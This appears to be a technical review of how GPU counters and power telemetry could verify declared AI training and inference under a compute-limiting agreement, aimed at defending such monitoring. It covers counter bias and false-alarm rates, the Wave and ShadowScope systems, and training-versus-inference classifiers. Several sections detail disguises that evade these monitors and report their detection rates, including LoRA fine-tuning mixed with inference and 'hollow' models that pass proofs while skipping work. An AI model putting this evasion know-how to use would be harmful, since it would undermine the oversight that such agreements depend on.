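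Contamination is less of a problem for a verifier that wants to know about everything that ran on a GPU, because any counts added by an undeclared program are part of what it wants to measure. Non-determinism matters more, but it affects some counters much more than others. *HPCCFA* (2026), which uses CPU counters to check that a program followed its intended path, relies only on counts that are the same in every run, such as the number of completed instructions. On a GPU, the number of tensor operations in a known kernel is similarly predictable, while DRAM traffic depends on what is in the cache. A verifier can therefore set a much tighter tolerance for tensor operations than for memory traffic.

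Researchers have also found that some processors overcount, recording more events than occur. *R5Detect* (2024), a study of attack detection on RISC-V processors, could not reproduce this. It rejects the view that counters are useless for security, but agrees that security should not depend on them alone. To deal with overcounting, it suggests comparing readings with a moving average instead of a fixed limit. This would work poorly for a verifier, because the average would also adapt to hidden training that ran all the time. Comparing the readings with a prediction from the trace avoids this problem.

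### How much work a bias could hide

If the verifier can't rule out a bias of a given size, it has to accept readings that are too high by that amount. The number of operations this leaves unaccounted for is:

*unaccounted operations = b × N × R × u × t*

Here *b* is the bias as a share of the declared work, *N* the number of GPUs, *R* each GPU's peak rate, *u* the average share of that peak used and *t* the length of the period. Running at 40 percent of their 989 TFLOPS peak for 90 days, 10,000 H100s perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. A bias of 5 percent leaves 1.5 × 10²⁴ of them unaccounted for.

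Whether that much unaccounted work is acceptable depends on the rule. Kimpson and colleagues give the example of a US executive order that temporarily required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The unaccounted work, 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, is 1.5 percent of that threshold, and hiding a run of that size within 90 days would take 650,000 H100s with the same bias and utilisation. But the draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and the unaccounted work is one and a half times that limit. The verifier would need to reduce the bias to about 3 percent to keep the unaccounted work below the limit, and to about 0.03 percent to keep it below the approval threshold of 10²².

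A 5 percent bias is realistic. At 40 percent of peak, it equals 2 percentage points, about the average error on H100s before Pedersen and colleagues corrected for padding. Their corrected error of 0.06 points would leave up to 4.6 × 10²² operations unaccounted for, well below the ban but above the approval threshold. The 0.06-point error was also measured on single multiplications of known size, repeated for minutes at a time. Karfakis and colleagues' predictions for whole steps on H100s were off by an average of 6.6 percent. If all the errors had been in the same direction, the gap would be 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

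Random errors of the same size matter far less. The fleet produces 78 billion one-second readings over 90 days. If each has an independent random error of 5 percent, the error in the total is only about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or less than two seconds of the fleet's work. If the error is instead constant for each GPU but varies by 5 percent from one GPU to another, averaging over 10,000 GPUs reduces it to 0.05 percent, or 1.5 × 10²² operations, and taking more readings does not reduce it further. The verifier therefore gains more from calibrating individual GPUs than from reading them more often.

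### False alarms across a fleet

A tolerance that seems strict for one reading can produce an unmanageable number of false alarms. If 1 percent of honest one-second readings fall outside the tolerance, 10,000 GPUs will produce 8.6 million false alarms a day, even if the verifier checks only one counter. The table shows how the number of false alarms changes with longer windows. The last column gives the margin above the prediction at which the verifier should expect one false alarm in 90 days, assuming that one-second readings have independent, normally distributed errors of 5 percent and no bias.

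| Window | Tests in 90 days | False alarms if 1% of honest windows fail | Margin for one expected false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second, one GPU | 78 billion | 780 million | 33% |
| One hour, one GPU | 21.6 million | 216,000 | 0.4% |
| One day, one GPU | 900,000 | 9,000 | 0.08% |
| One day, whole fleet | 90 | About 1 | Less than 0.001% |

With one-second windows, the margin has to be so wide that the GPU could do a third more work than declared without raising an alarm. Over an hour or longer, random error almost disappears and the margin depends mainly on bias. Adding a 2 percent allowance for bias, for example, would bring the hourly margin to 2.4 percent and the daily margin to about 2.1 percent.

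Real errors are unlikely to follow a normal distribution that far out, and they are not independent. If a driver update changes the padding of a common kernel, thousands of GPUs may exceed their margins at once. The verifier should group alarms by kernel, driver version and GPU model before counting them, because alarms with the same cause need only one explanation. The verifier also can't measure very low false-alarm rates directly. To observe a rate of one in 900,000 GPU-days, it would need about 900,000 GPU-days of work already known to be honest, which is the entire fleet's work over the 90 days.

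Accepting a higher false-alarm rate and following up each alarm is more practical. At a rate of 1 percent, the daily test flags 9,000 honest GPU-days. If the verifier then reruns some of the declared kernels from each, and this second test has an independent false-alarm rate of 1 percent, about 90 remain for inspectors to examine. However, each extra stage also adds another chance of missing a real violation.

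The verifier also needs more than one window length. A hidden run that takes over 500 GPUs for a day would be obvious in those GPUs' daily readings but would raise the fleet's total by a much smaller percentage. The same work spread evenly over 10,000 GPUs might stay within the margin on each, and the verifier could detect it only by adding up small excesses over many GPUs and days. A small bias does the most damage in that sum, because a 2 percent error in the prediction looks the same as 2 percent of hidden work. Before using the sum as evidence, the verifier should measure the bias on known workloads that resemble the declared ones, using the same GPU models, drivers and number formats, and treat any bias it can't correct as possible hidden work.

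## Experiments that check declared computation against counters

Engineers usually measure counter errors on workloads that nobody is trying to disguise, but Wave and ShadowScope use per-kernel counters to look for computation that differs from what it should be. Wave tests claims about the size of a language model, and ShadowScope compares a program's kernels with a trusted earlier run. Both address only part of the problem, because neither checks a whole kernel trace.

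### Wave's tests of model size

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses counters to oversee language models without access to their weights. Its code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, covers claims that a model meets a minimum size, which a cloud provider may promise its customers, or stays within a maximum size, which a rule may set. Wave runs the model under Nsight Compute to get counter values for each kernel, then searches for a model that would break the claim and still produce those values. If it finds one, the claim fails. This reverses the feasible-set test by starting from the readings and working back to the models that could have caused them.

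The counters reveal a model's dimensions because they depend on the sizes of its weight matrices. In a simple transformer, each layer starts by multiplying the token vectors by three square matrices, called Q, K and V, whose sides equal the hidden size *d*. With two-byte weights, a kernel that computes all three products has to load about this many bytes:

*QKV bytes ≈ 2 × 3d² = 6d²*

A load of 101 MB therefore implies a hidden size of about 4,096. For *b* tokens, the same kernel performs 6*bd*² operations. A typical layer has 12*d*² weights in total, so a model with *L* layers performs about this many:

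*total operations ≈ 24bd²L*

Dividing the total by the number of operations in one QKV kernel gives 4*L*, so the verifier can calculate the number of layers without knowing how many requests the server handled together.

A large model and a smaller one with a bigger batch can have the same operation count. A 32-layer model with a hidden size of 4,096 needs 1.3 × 10¹⁰ operations to produce one token for one request. A model half as wide needs the same number of operations to produce one token for each of four requests, but its QKV kernels load only 25 MB each, so the two models can be distinguished by the bytes they load.

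Load bytes can also be misleading, because they depend on the number format and the design of the attention layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the K and V matrices are a quarter as wide as Q, so the kernel loads about 50 MB. A verifier who assumed all three matrices were square would estimate a hidden size of 2,900 instead of 4,096.

In Wave's minimum-size test, each model generates two tokens, the first from prefill and the second from decode, and the software checks only the decode step. Decode suits this test because each weight usually needs loading only once per step, while a large prefill kernel may read the same weights several times.

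Xu and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models of various sizes, using an H100 and two consumer cards, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5080. For each model they tried one true claim and one false one. The sept-usc repository defines the errors as follows, along with those for the maximum-size test:

| Claim | Limit, relative to the true size | Is the claim true? | Correct result | Error if Wave gets it wrong |
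|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | 0.75 | Yes | No smaller model fits the readings | False positive |
| Minimum size | 1.25 | No | A model below the limit fits | False negative |
| Maximum size | 0.75 | No | A model above the limit fits | False negative |
| Maximum size | 1.25 | Yes | No larger model fits the readings | False positive |

For a model with 8 billion parameters, these limits would be 6 billion and 10 billion. The tests don't show how Wave would perform with a limit of 7.5 billion. As the limit approaches the true size, more models on the wrong side of it will fit the readings, so even an honest operator would eventually fail. A rule based on this test would need a margin between the size an operator declares and the size it has to prove.

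### Splitting a layer into smaller operations

An operator could try to make a model look smaller by dividing each of its matrix products into several smaller ones. A verifier who estimated the hidden size from a single kernel would then underestimate it. But the smaller products still have to do all the work of the original, so their operations and weights add up to at least the same totals. The hard part is deciding which kernels belong together. Honest operators also split layers when they use tensor parallelism, so a split is not evidence of cheating.

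Wave's maximum-size test includes splits of this kind. The sept-usc repository has data for one unsplit case, three in which every linear layer is split, and ten with one to five randomly chosen splits. All use a hidden size of 1,024 and a batch of four. A layer of that size has about 12.6 million weights, compared with about 250 million in the earlier 8-billion-parameter example.

Thirteen split cases are too few to establish a low error rate. Even if Wave had caught a violation in all of them, and the cases were a random sample of what operators might try, the true miss rate could be as high as 21 percent at 95 percent confidence. Random splits also don't represent a determined operator, who would choose splits to defeat the test.

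### Two descriptions of Wave

Rahman and Tajdari instead describe Wave as identifying inference workloads with 87 to 93 percent accuracy, using 24 counters per kernel, and as separating "inference families". The repository has scripts for the size tests and for measuring overhead, but none for classifying a workload by family. Gong, Liu and Li, who all worked on Wave, also describe it in *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) as a check on whether the observed execution is consistent with the claimed model.

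The accuracy figures therefore probably refer to the size tests, which include three families of models. The repository's description doesn't give error rates that would settle this. If the figures refer to the size tests, Wave was wrong 7 to 13 percent of the time, on a test where guessing would be right half the time.

A verifier would also need to know how those errors divide between false positives and false negatives. With ten percent false positives, it would accuse many honest operators. It might tolerate the same share of false negatives if it tested each operator repeatedly, but repeated tests wouldn't correct a consistent error, such as misjudging a model because of its unusual attention layers.

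### The cost of profiling every kernel

Rahman and Tajdari put Wave's runtime overhead at 1,200 to 5,300 percent, so a minute of inference would take between 13 and 54 minutes. Much of this overhead comes from Nsight Compute, which reruns each kernel and restores the GPU's memory between runs. The sept-usc repository includes overhead measurements for one timing metric and for the full set, which helps separate the profiler's basic overhead from that of collecting more counters.

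An operator that profiled all its work this way would need 13 to 54 times as many GPUs to serve the same customers. Profiling a random 0.1 percent of the work would require only about 1.2 to 5.3 percent more GPUs. The overhead might also be lower on a large model, because part of it is fixed for each kernel and larger models have kernels that run longer.

However, an operator would notice the slowdown from profiling and know which work the verifier was checking, so it could run the declared model during those periods and something else the rest of the time. The verifier can avoid this by profiling a rerun on its own GPUs, after the operator has committed to what it ran. The live service then runs at full speed, and the verifier only has to check that the service's ordinary counter averages agree with the profiled rerun.

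*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) gives an idea of how much computation such reruns would take. Its example model uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Rerunning 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens would take about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly one part in 100,000 of the example's daily workload. One H100 running at 40 percent of peak would need 2.7 hours. With Wave's overhead, it would need about 35 to 145 hours, so a verifier with a few dozen GPUs could finish in an afternoon.

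### Correct outputs from less work

An operator can do less work than it declared and still produce outputs that match a rerun. Gong and colleagues demonstrate this for zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider prove, without revealing the weights, that an output came from a model with a declared structure. They build a large model in which some layers change nothing and others contain duplicate numbers. A much smaller model gives exactly the same outputs, so the provider can run the small one and still produce a valid proof for the large one.

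In one experiment, the provider declared a model with 12 layers and a hidden size of 1,024 but ran one with 6 layers and a hidden size of 512. The declared model would have taken 2.4 times as long for prefill and 3.1 times as long for decode. In theory, the declared model needed 7.8 times as many operations for decode, so the provider could skip about 87 percent of the declared decode arithmetic.

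This makes matching replies weaker evidence that *skipped*, the declared work that never ran, is close to zero. An operator could declare a hollow model, serve customers with the small one inside it, and train another model in the time saved. The replies would match a rerun of the declared model, and the tensor activity would match too if the operator chose the amount of training carefully. Counters for individual kernels would be harder to match, because the small model's kernels load fewer bytes. The verifier could also check the weights for inactive layers and duplicates. Gong and colleagues consider only cases where the weights are secret, and leave open how well telemetry would detect the attack.

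*FlashProve-Next* (2026) has a similar limit. It proposes proofs that a provider holds a record of a computation that follows its declared configuration, but these proofs are "not about which GPU executed what". Counters could supply that information, but some secrecy would be lost. The proofs are meant to hide the model's width, layer count and number format, and Wave's method extracts dimensions from counter readings.

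### ShadowScope's stored references

*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes software meant to protect GPU programs from outside attackers. The software records the counters while a trusted copy of the program runs, then compares later runs with this reference. It checks each kernel separately, so a delay in one doesn't throw off the comparison for the kernels that follow.

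To mark where each kernel starts and ends, the program launches a tiny marker kernel before and after it. The markers perform compare-and-swap, which changes a value in memory only if it matches an expected value. Ordinary GPU programs rarely use this operation, so a spike in its counter indicates a boundary. The markers can also encode the kernel's input and grid sizes in the counters, and the checking software uses these sizes to select the right reference.

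ShadowScope reads the counters repeatedly while a kernel runs, producing a curve for each counter. It slides the new curve along the reference curve to find the best alignment and accepts the segment if the correlation between the two is above 0.8. It raises an alarm only after four rejections in a row.

Almusaddar and colleagues tested four attacks. A buffer overflow writes past the end of allocated memory to redirect the program to the attacker's code, and a "mind control" attack makes a neural network skip some of its layers. Rowhammer accesses memory so rapidly that nearby bits can flip, and the slowdown attack delays memory with unnecessary maintenance. For each program, the researchers collected 100 reference runs, 100 normal runs and 100 runs under attack.

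| Attack | GPU | Programs | Average detection rate | Average false-positive rate | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Tesla V100 | 7 | 96% | 9% | 25% |
| Skipped layers | Tesla V100 | 4 neural networks | 95% | 2% | 4% |
| Rowhammer | GeForce RTX 4060 | 7 | 100% | 4% | 12% |
| Slowdown | GeForce RTX 4060 | 7 | 100% | 4% | 12% |

The skipped-layer test is the most relevant to a kernel trace because the expected work never ran. ShadowScope detected every attack on AlexNet and SqueezeNet, but only 92 percent on CifarNet and 89 percent on ResNet-50. All four are image classifiers, far smaller than current language models.

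On a GPU that ran one decode step every 6 milliseconds, even a 2 percent false-positive rate per step would produce 288,000 false alarms a day. False-positive rates were highest for short kernels, because the software could not take even 20 readings of some of them on the V100. On the RTX 4060, accuracy fell with fewer than 50 readings per kernel.

Language models would make this problem much worse. If each of 32 layers used seven kernels, a 6-millisecond decode step would leave about 27 microseconds per kernel. Taking 50 readings in that time would require sampling the counters about every half microsecond, compared with every 100 microseconds in Pedersen and colleagues' fast sampling. A verifier would do better to compare each kernel's total counts than the shape of its curve.

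Totals would also fix a weakness in the correlation test, which ignores scale. A kernel that did twice the expected work at twice the rate could still pass, and a verifier who wants to limit the amount of computation mainly needs to detect that extra work.

Other workloads running on the GPU make the comparison harder. Almusaddar and colleagues measured how closely runs of AlexNet resembled a baseline, using a score where 1 is a perfect match. The score averaged 0.982 when AlexNet ran alone, 0.953 alongside other copies of itself, and 0.897 alongside a program that adds lists of numbers. They expect more false positives at the lowest score, but didn't measure detection rates under these conditions.

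### Moving the check onto the chip

To get around the limits of NVIDIA's counters, Almusaddar and colleagues designed a hardware version called ShadowScope+. Each SM would have eight counters, and a new on-chip unit would add up their values at the end of each sampling window. The unit would compare the totals with a reference stored in the GPU's memory and stop the kernel if they differed too much. Because it uses totals, this version would detect a kernel that did twice the expected work.

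The design was tested in a simulator set up to resemble a GTX 480, a 2010 gaming card with 15 SMs. The checks slowed programs by an average of 4.6 percent, ranging from 0.4 percent for a sorting program to 9.2 percent for CifarNet. Most of the slowdown came from competition for memory and the chip's internal network, so memory-bound work such as decode might be nearer the top of that range. The checks would add about 0.03 percent to the chip's area.

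The design detected skipped layers in AlexNet and CifarNet, and runs under buffer-overflow attacks looked very different from normal ones. However, Almusaddar and colleagues report no false-positive rate for it. Counter readings for a correctly declared kernel may also vary more on a chip with 132 SMs than on one with 15, because the hardware has many more ways to schedule the kernel's blocks. The 4.6 percent figure is therefore good evidence that a chip can check counters with little overhead, but weak evidence of how accurate the check would be on an H100.

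### Whom each system trusts

Wave and ShadowScope make different assumptions about who might cheat:

| | Wave | ShadowScope |
|---|---|---|
| Claim under test | The model is above or below a size limit | Each kernel behaves as it did in a trusted run |
| Source of the expected values | Calculations from the model's dimensions | Stored counter readings |
| Possible cheater | Whoever runs the model | An outsider attacking the program |
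| What the system trusts | The counter readings | The counter readings, the program's owner and the reference runs |

ShadowScope assumes an attacker who can launch kernels on the GPU but can't change the counter data or the software that collects it. The GPU's owner inserts the markers and records the references, and has good reason to do both honestly. Under an agreement on AI training, the verifier would be checking the owner. The markers would then be unverified claims by the owner, and the owner's references might include hidden training, a weakness they would share with Kimpson's recordings of supply current. The verifier would have to record its own references and check the markers against a trace that the owner had already committed to.

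ShadowScope's software can also miss undeclared work, because NVIDIA's CUPTI interface can profile only kernels in the same context as the profiler (the same program's workspace on the GPU). If the operator ran hidden training as a separate program, ShadowScope could detect it only indirectly, through its effects on the program under test. Outside attackers usually have to interfere with the victim's program, but an operator can run a separate one. A verifier therefore needs counters that cover the whole GPU, including the times between declared kernels.

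### From single kernels to a full trace

Training would probably be easier to check in full. Most training runs repeat the same step thousands of times with the same tensor shapes, so the verifier could profile a few steps on its own hardware and use them as a reference for the rest. It would need separate references for occasional work, such as testing the model or saving a copy of it. The profile would also have to include the backward pass, the optimizer and the traffic between GPUs. Wave tests only forward passes, and neither system's published tests include a model divided among several GPUs.

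In serving, the shapes change constantly as requests arrive and finish, so storing a reference for every possible step would be impractical. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) offers a way to store fewer references. It matches the kernels of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, to their Nsight Compute readings and examines the tile sizes that NVIDIA's matrix library can choose. For small decode batches, every option pads the matrix well beyond the number of requests, typically to 64 rows. Batches of 10 and 50 may therefore need the same number of tensor operations, and one reference could cover both. Attention would still need its own predictions because its memory traffic grows with the length of each conversation.

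Models of the chip could replace some of the references. Wang and colleagues use measurements from one GPU to predict how long the same kernels would take on another. Across nine NVIDIA GPUs, their predictions were off by an average of 8.3 percent for single kernels and 2.0 percent for full language-model inference runs. A verifier could use this method to check the durations in a trace from a GPU it doesn't own. *Omniwise* (2025) uses a small language model to predict a kernel's counters without running it, and 90 percent of its predictions were within 10 percent of the measured value. These predictions are accurate enough to pick out suspicious kernels for a rerun, but not to reveal a few percent of hidden work.

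*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, another recent paper, uses no trace and instead looks for patterns in a single GPU's power use that distinguish language-model training from other workloads. This approach doesn't need references to individual kernels, but it lacks the specific predictions that a trace provides.

No published experiment seems to have tested a complete trace of real training or serving against live counters. One team could run a service on an eight-GPU server for several weeks, logging every kernel and recording the usual DCGM fields. In randomly chosen hours, the team would add unlogged training that used 1, 5 or 20 percent of the tensor cores' time. In other hours, it would replace some of the declared inference with training, keeping the total number of operations the same. A second team would receive only the traces and counter readings and try to identify the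 altered hours. The results would show how detection and false-alarm rates change with the amount of hidden work, and whether replacing declared work is harder to detect than adding to it.

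## Whether counter statistics separate training from inference

Without a trace, for example where an operator's log has a gap, a verifier has no prediction to test and can only classify the workload from its counter readings. Classification could also help the verifier choose which parts of a long log to examine first. The readings can separate training from inference quite reliably when the operator isn't trying to hide anything. Disguised training is harder to detect, and some honest inference resembles training closely enough that a simple test could misclassify it.

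### A classifier using nine basic readings

In a June 2026 study, Rahman and Tajdari read nine signals from NVML once a second: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power, temperature, the SM and memory clocks, and PCIe traffic in each direction. Reading them doesn't noticeably slow the GPU. They collected 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop's RTX 4050 to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, they tried to make the training look like something else.

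Rahman and Tajdari calculated 166 statistics for each 30-second window, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, used these to label each window as training or not. It was right 98.2 percent of the time on runs it had not learned from. It detected 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work. Rahman and Tajdari introduce these figures as results for undisguised workloads, but the 98.2 percent comes from 1,396 runs, which is nearly the whole collection, so it must include disguised runs too.

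A false-positive rate of 3.06 percent is too high for the verifier to investigate every flagged window. If the rate applied to each window, a GPU doing only honest inference would trigger about 88 false alarms a day. The share of alarms that are correct also falls as training becomes rarer. Training made up 62 percent of the runs in this collection, but if it made up 1 percent of the windows in a data centre, only about one alarm in four would be correct. The verifier could reduce false alarms by raising the classifier's threshold, but it would then miss more training.

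Lengthening the window from 15 seconds to two minutes barely improved accuracy, which stayed between 98.2 and 99.0 percent. Random errors should shrink with more data, so this suggests that the classifier consistently misjudges certain workloads. An honest operator running one of those workloads might trigger false alarms for as long as it runs.

Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, rotating which model they left out. It was 100 percent accurate on every model except the B200, for which the paper gives both 99.4 and 99.8 percent. The classifier had probably seen many of the same programs on the other GPUs, so this is a better test of new hardware than of new workloads. When they held out an undisguised workload instead, accuracy averaged 97.6 percent. Training on only one GPU model was less reliable, and a classifier trained on a consumer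 card was sometimes less than 50 percent accurate on data-centre GPUs.

### Disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they wrote new disguises aimed at the classifier's weaknesses and retrained it. They ended up with 20 families of disguise. To estimate how the classifier would handle an unfamiliar one, they left out one family at a time, retrained it on the others, and tested it on the missing family. The ranges below cover the families in each round.

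| Round | Broad class of disguise | Detected by the previous classifier | Detected after retraining on other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how heavily training uses the GPU | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other programs | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combinations of earlier methods | 83–100% | 98–100% |
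| 4, several GPUs | Multi-GPU versions of earlier methods | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

In the last column, detection averages 95.2 percent over the 18 families from the first four rounds and 92.2 percent over all 20. After the classifier was trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time.

The last column may overstate how well the classifier would detect a new kind of disguise, because it had usually trained on disguises closely related to the family left out. For example, all four multi-GPU families are versions of two methods from round three. The previous classifier, which had not trained on any multi-GPU disguises, detected between 71 and 100 percent of them. Detection reached 99.6 percent or more only after the classifier had trained on the other three families. The previous classifier's results are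 probably a better guide to how well a new kind of disguise would be detected.

In round five, the attacker could inspect the classifier from round four. Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. Under an international agreement, such access might be normal, because a state would probably want to inspect any software that could be used to accuse it of a violation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) assume in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that the operator knows the detector and its alarm threshold. The 43 to 87 percent range is therefore more relevant to such an agreement than the averages above 90 percent.

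Disguising training also slows it down. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a well-resourced state could accept training 20 percent slower in order to make it look like inference. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested four disguises on an H200 and found that they cut training throughput by 28 to 69 percent compared with ordinary fine-tuning. At the upper end, a run would take a little over three times as long, which would be a serious handicap for a company racing its competitors. But an operator hiding a run in 1 percent of a 10,000-GPU facility could make up for the slowdown by using about 3 percent.

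Rahman and Tajdari tested only single servers with up to eight GPUs, so their results don't cover training spread over many servers. They wrote all their disguises in PyTorch and did not test any that use custom kernels. They also assume that the readings are genuine. Rahman acknowledges that an evader could falsify NVML readings in *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a Manifund funding proposal for a follow-up project. The project would add external sensors.

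### Tensor and NVLink counters

Rahman and Tajdari write that their classifier learned to recognise the NVLink traffic of fully sharded training, but none of its nine signals measures NVLink traffic. One signal measures PCIe traffic, but GPUs connected by NVLink exchange most of their data without using PCIe. The classifier probably picked up indirect effects, such as changes in power and utilization while the GPUs waited for each other. They also list sustained tensor-core use among the signals that separate AI from other work, though none of the nine measures it. Their high detection rates for multi-GPU training are good evidence about basic NVML readings, but not about NVLink or tensor counters.

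No published study seems to have tested DCGM's tensor and NVLink fields against an operator who disguises training. Rahman and Tajdari mention both only as possible additions. Monfared and colleagues run their own timing and memory probes instead of using the manufacturer's counters. *TRACE artifact*, the code and data from a study of what telemetry can reveal about large training runs, includes 20,284 synthetic cases and reports how often evasion succeeds in them. However, the expected answers use the same constants as the rules under test. According to its documentation, a match therefore shows that the rules are consistent but not that they would detect real training.

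The extra DCGM fields would probably help. Tensor activity measures matrix arithmetic more directly than power does, and NVLink counters would show exchanges between GPUs, though inference can cause these too. Researchers could test this by repeating the five rounds with these fields included and measuring how much detection of each unseen disguise improves.

### Patterns in power over time

The single-GPU power study mentioned earlier, *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, comes from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. The researchers recorded Llama and Qwen language models during training and inference. They also recorded the training of BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words, and ResNet-50, an image classifier. They trained their verifier only on recordings of Llama training, then used it to measure how far each new recording was from those examples.

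Qwen training was close to the Llama examples, while inference and ResNet-50 training were further away. This suggests that the pattern of language-model training is similar across model families. BERT was near the boundary, so the method seems to measure a degree of similarity and may not give a clear answer for every kind of training. The paper's abstract reports no error rates or tests against disguised training, so the result is a promising sign that the pattern exists but doesn't show how often a verifier would be wrong.

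A classifier that learns only from examples of training suits an operator who wants to show that it trained an approved model. It is less suited to enforcing a ban on training, because an operator could evade it by making training look unusual, without having to make it look like inference. A verifier could instead learn from approved inference and flag anything that doesn't resemble it. That would be harder to evade, but any new honest workload could raise a false alarm.

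### The energy argument

Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator can't completely disguise training because of the energy it needs. Since training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, they expect it to use three times as much energy. An operator could spread this energy use over time or train less, but could not train without it.

The claim about computation is sound for ordinary training, leaving aside recomputation and frozen weights. The step from computation to energy is weaker. *The Energy Consumption of Transformer Fine-Tuning* (2026) models energy as the sum of computation, memory traffic and fixed overheads, and finds that dividing the work among GPUs also affects energy use. Memory traffic matters most during decode.

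*Position* (2026), a paper on the energy cost of inference, estimates that decode uses about 9 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, compared with 0.7 for an H100 at peak speed. The calculation assumes 200 billion parameters, although the paper describes the models as 65-billion class. With 65 billion parameters, the estimate would be about 27 picojoules.

The earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter model shows how this can cancel out the three-to-one ratio. If a training step on 8,192 tokens takes one second, the GPU spends 0.12 milliseconds on each token. A decode step for 64 requests takes about 6 milliseconds if the GPU reads only the weights, or 0.09 milliseconds per token. With 2,000 tokens of context per request, the GPU also reads the KV cache, which raises the time to about 0.19 milliseconds per token. Decode usually draws less power than training, but even at two-thirds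 of the power, generating a token with that much context would take about as much energy as training on one.

Prefill fits the argument better because, like training, it is limited by arithmetic. But prefill of three times as many tokens would produce the same tensor activity as training and use roughly as much energy. The verifier can therefore use energy to tell the two apart only if it knows the token count from another source, such as a traffic record.

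Rahman and Tajdari cite measurements from Microsoft's data centres that show training drawing more power than inference. But this is a difference between typical workloads, and a server running only prefill might draw nearly as much power as one doing training. The classifier's success is not strong evidence for the energy argument either, because in the two-stage version that Rahman and Tajdari propose for deployment, the stage that separates training from inference doesn't use absolute power levels. It uses the shape and rhythm of the readings, so an operator can't evade it just by matching the average power of an inference service.

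### Prefill-heavy serving

Some services mostly process long documents and generate short answers, and some operators use separate GPUs for prefill and decode. In both cases, a GPU may spend nearly all its time on prefill, which resembles the forward pass of training.

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether arithmetic intensity, the ratio of operations to memory traffic, could separate training from other work. They ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, including image classification and language-model prefill and decode. Of these, 101 (35 percent) fell within the range they had measured for training, and prefill with 32-bit numbers matched training almost exactly. A verifier who used this ratio would therefore flag many honest workloads, and needs to look at how the readings change over time.

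Gargiulo and Kulp made a more direct comparison by recording 17 language models on one H200 during training and during forward passes with no decode. Both used the same batch size for each model, except in some runs that accumulated gradients. Their classifier used the current flowing to the GPU to separate training, inference and non-AI work, with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen. The optimizer update was the most recognisable part of training, because memory limits it and the GPU draws less power while it runs.

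This result shows that prefill and training differ physically, but not that ordinary counter readings capture the difference. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the current about 10 million times a second, and their accuracy was still 95 percent at 38,000 samples a second. DCGM takes at most ten readings a second, which is too few to show the 9-millisecond optimizer update in the earlier eight-GPU example. The update takes longer when one GPU holds the whole model, so a verifier might see it at DCGM's fastest sampling rate.

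### Small-adapter fine-tuning

An operator can also adapt a model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. This weakens several signs of training, because the backward pass needs fewer matrix products and the optimizer changes only the added matrices.

Suppose the adapters for the 8-billion-parameter model have 40 million parameters. At the earlier rate of about 30 bytes of memory traffic per parameter, the optimizer update would move 1.2 GB and take less than half a millisecond. If several GPUs trained copies of the model together, they would combine only 80 MB of 16-bit gradients, compared with 16 GB when training all the parameters. The backward pass would still add a lot of arithmetic, but the verifier could mistake that for more prefill.

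The hardest disguise to detect in both studies used LoRA. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 42.6 percent of LoRA training when an attacker who knew the classifier mixed the training with inference and the classifier had not seen that family of disguises before. Gargiulo and Kulp detected a similar disguise 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule based on the brief drop in current during the optimizer update raised this to at least 98 percent. However, they designed the rule after seeing which disguise their classifier missed, so the higher figure doesn't show how well it would detect a new one. Their comparison with Rahman and Tajdari also gives the average for unseen disguises as 98.2 percent, when the correct figure is 92.2 percent.

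Many LoRA runs would be too small to matter under a limit on operations. At four operations per parameter per token, training adapters for the 8-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, around 1/300 of the 10²² threshold at which the draft agreement would require approval. A rule might instead ban any change to a model, for example because a small amount of fine-tuning could remove its safety training. Poor detection of LoRA is a bigger problem for that kind of rule.

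### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes answers, software scores them, and the training program updates the weights to make good answers more likely. Writing the answers is inference, and it runs the same kinds of GPU kernels as serving customers does.

Inference can take up most of the GPU time. In the energy example, generating a token with a long context takes 0.19 milliseconds and training on it takes 0.12. If the operator trained on every token it generated, generation would take about 60 percent of the GPU time but only a quarter of the operations. If the operator discarded three-quarters of the answers and trained on the rest, generation would take 86 percent of the time. Most 30-second windows might then be mostly or entirely inference, and labeling them as inference would be correct.

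Rahman and Tajdari do not list any reinforcement learning among their workloads. Their closest cases are disguises that mix training with inference on one GPU. The retrained classifier detected these 87 to 100 percent of the time, even with that family of disguises left out of its training data. These results are only a rough guide to reinforcement learning, because the proportions and timing of training and inference could be very different there.

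Many operators generate answers on one group of GPUs and update the weights on another. The GPUs that update the weights should look like they are doing ordinary training. The GPUs that generate answers are doing real inference, so their tensor and memory activity can't show what the answers are for. New weights arriving regularly would be a better clue. For the 8-billion-parameter model, each update would add 16 GB of incoming traffic. A service for customers also loads new weights occasionally, but is unlikely to do so hundreds of times a day.

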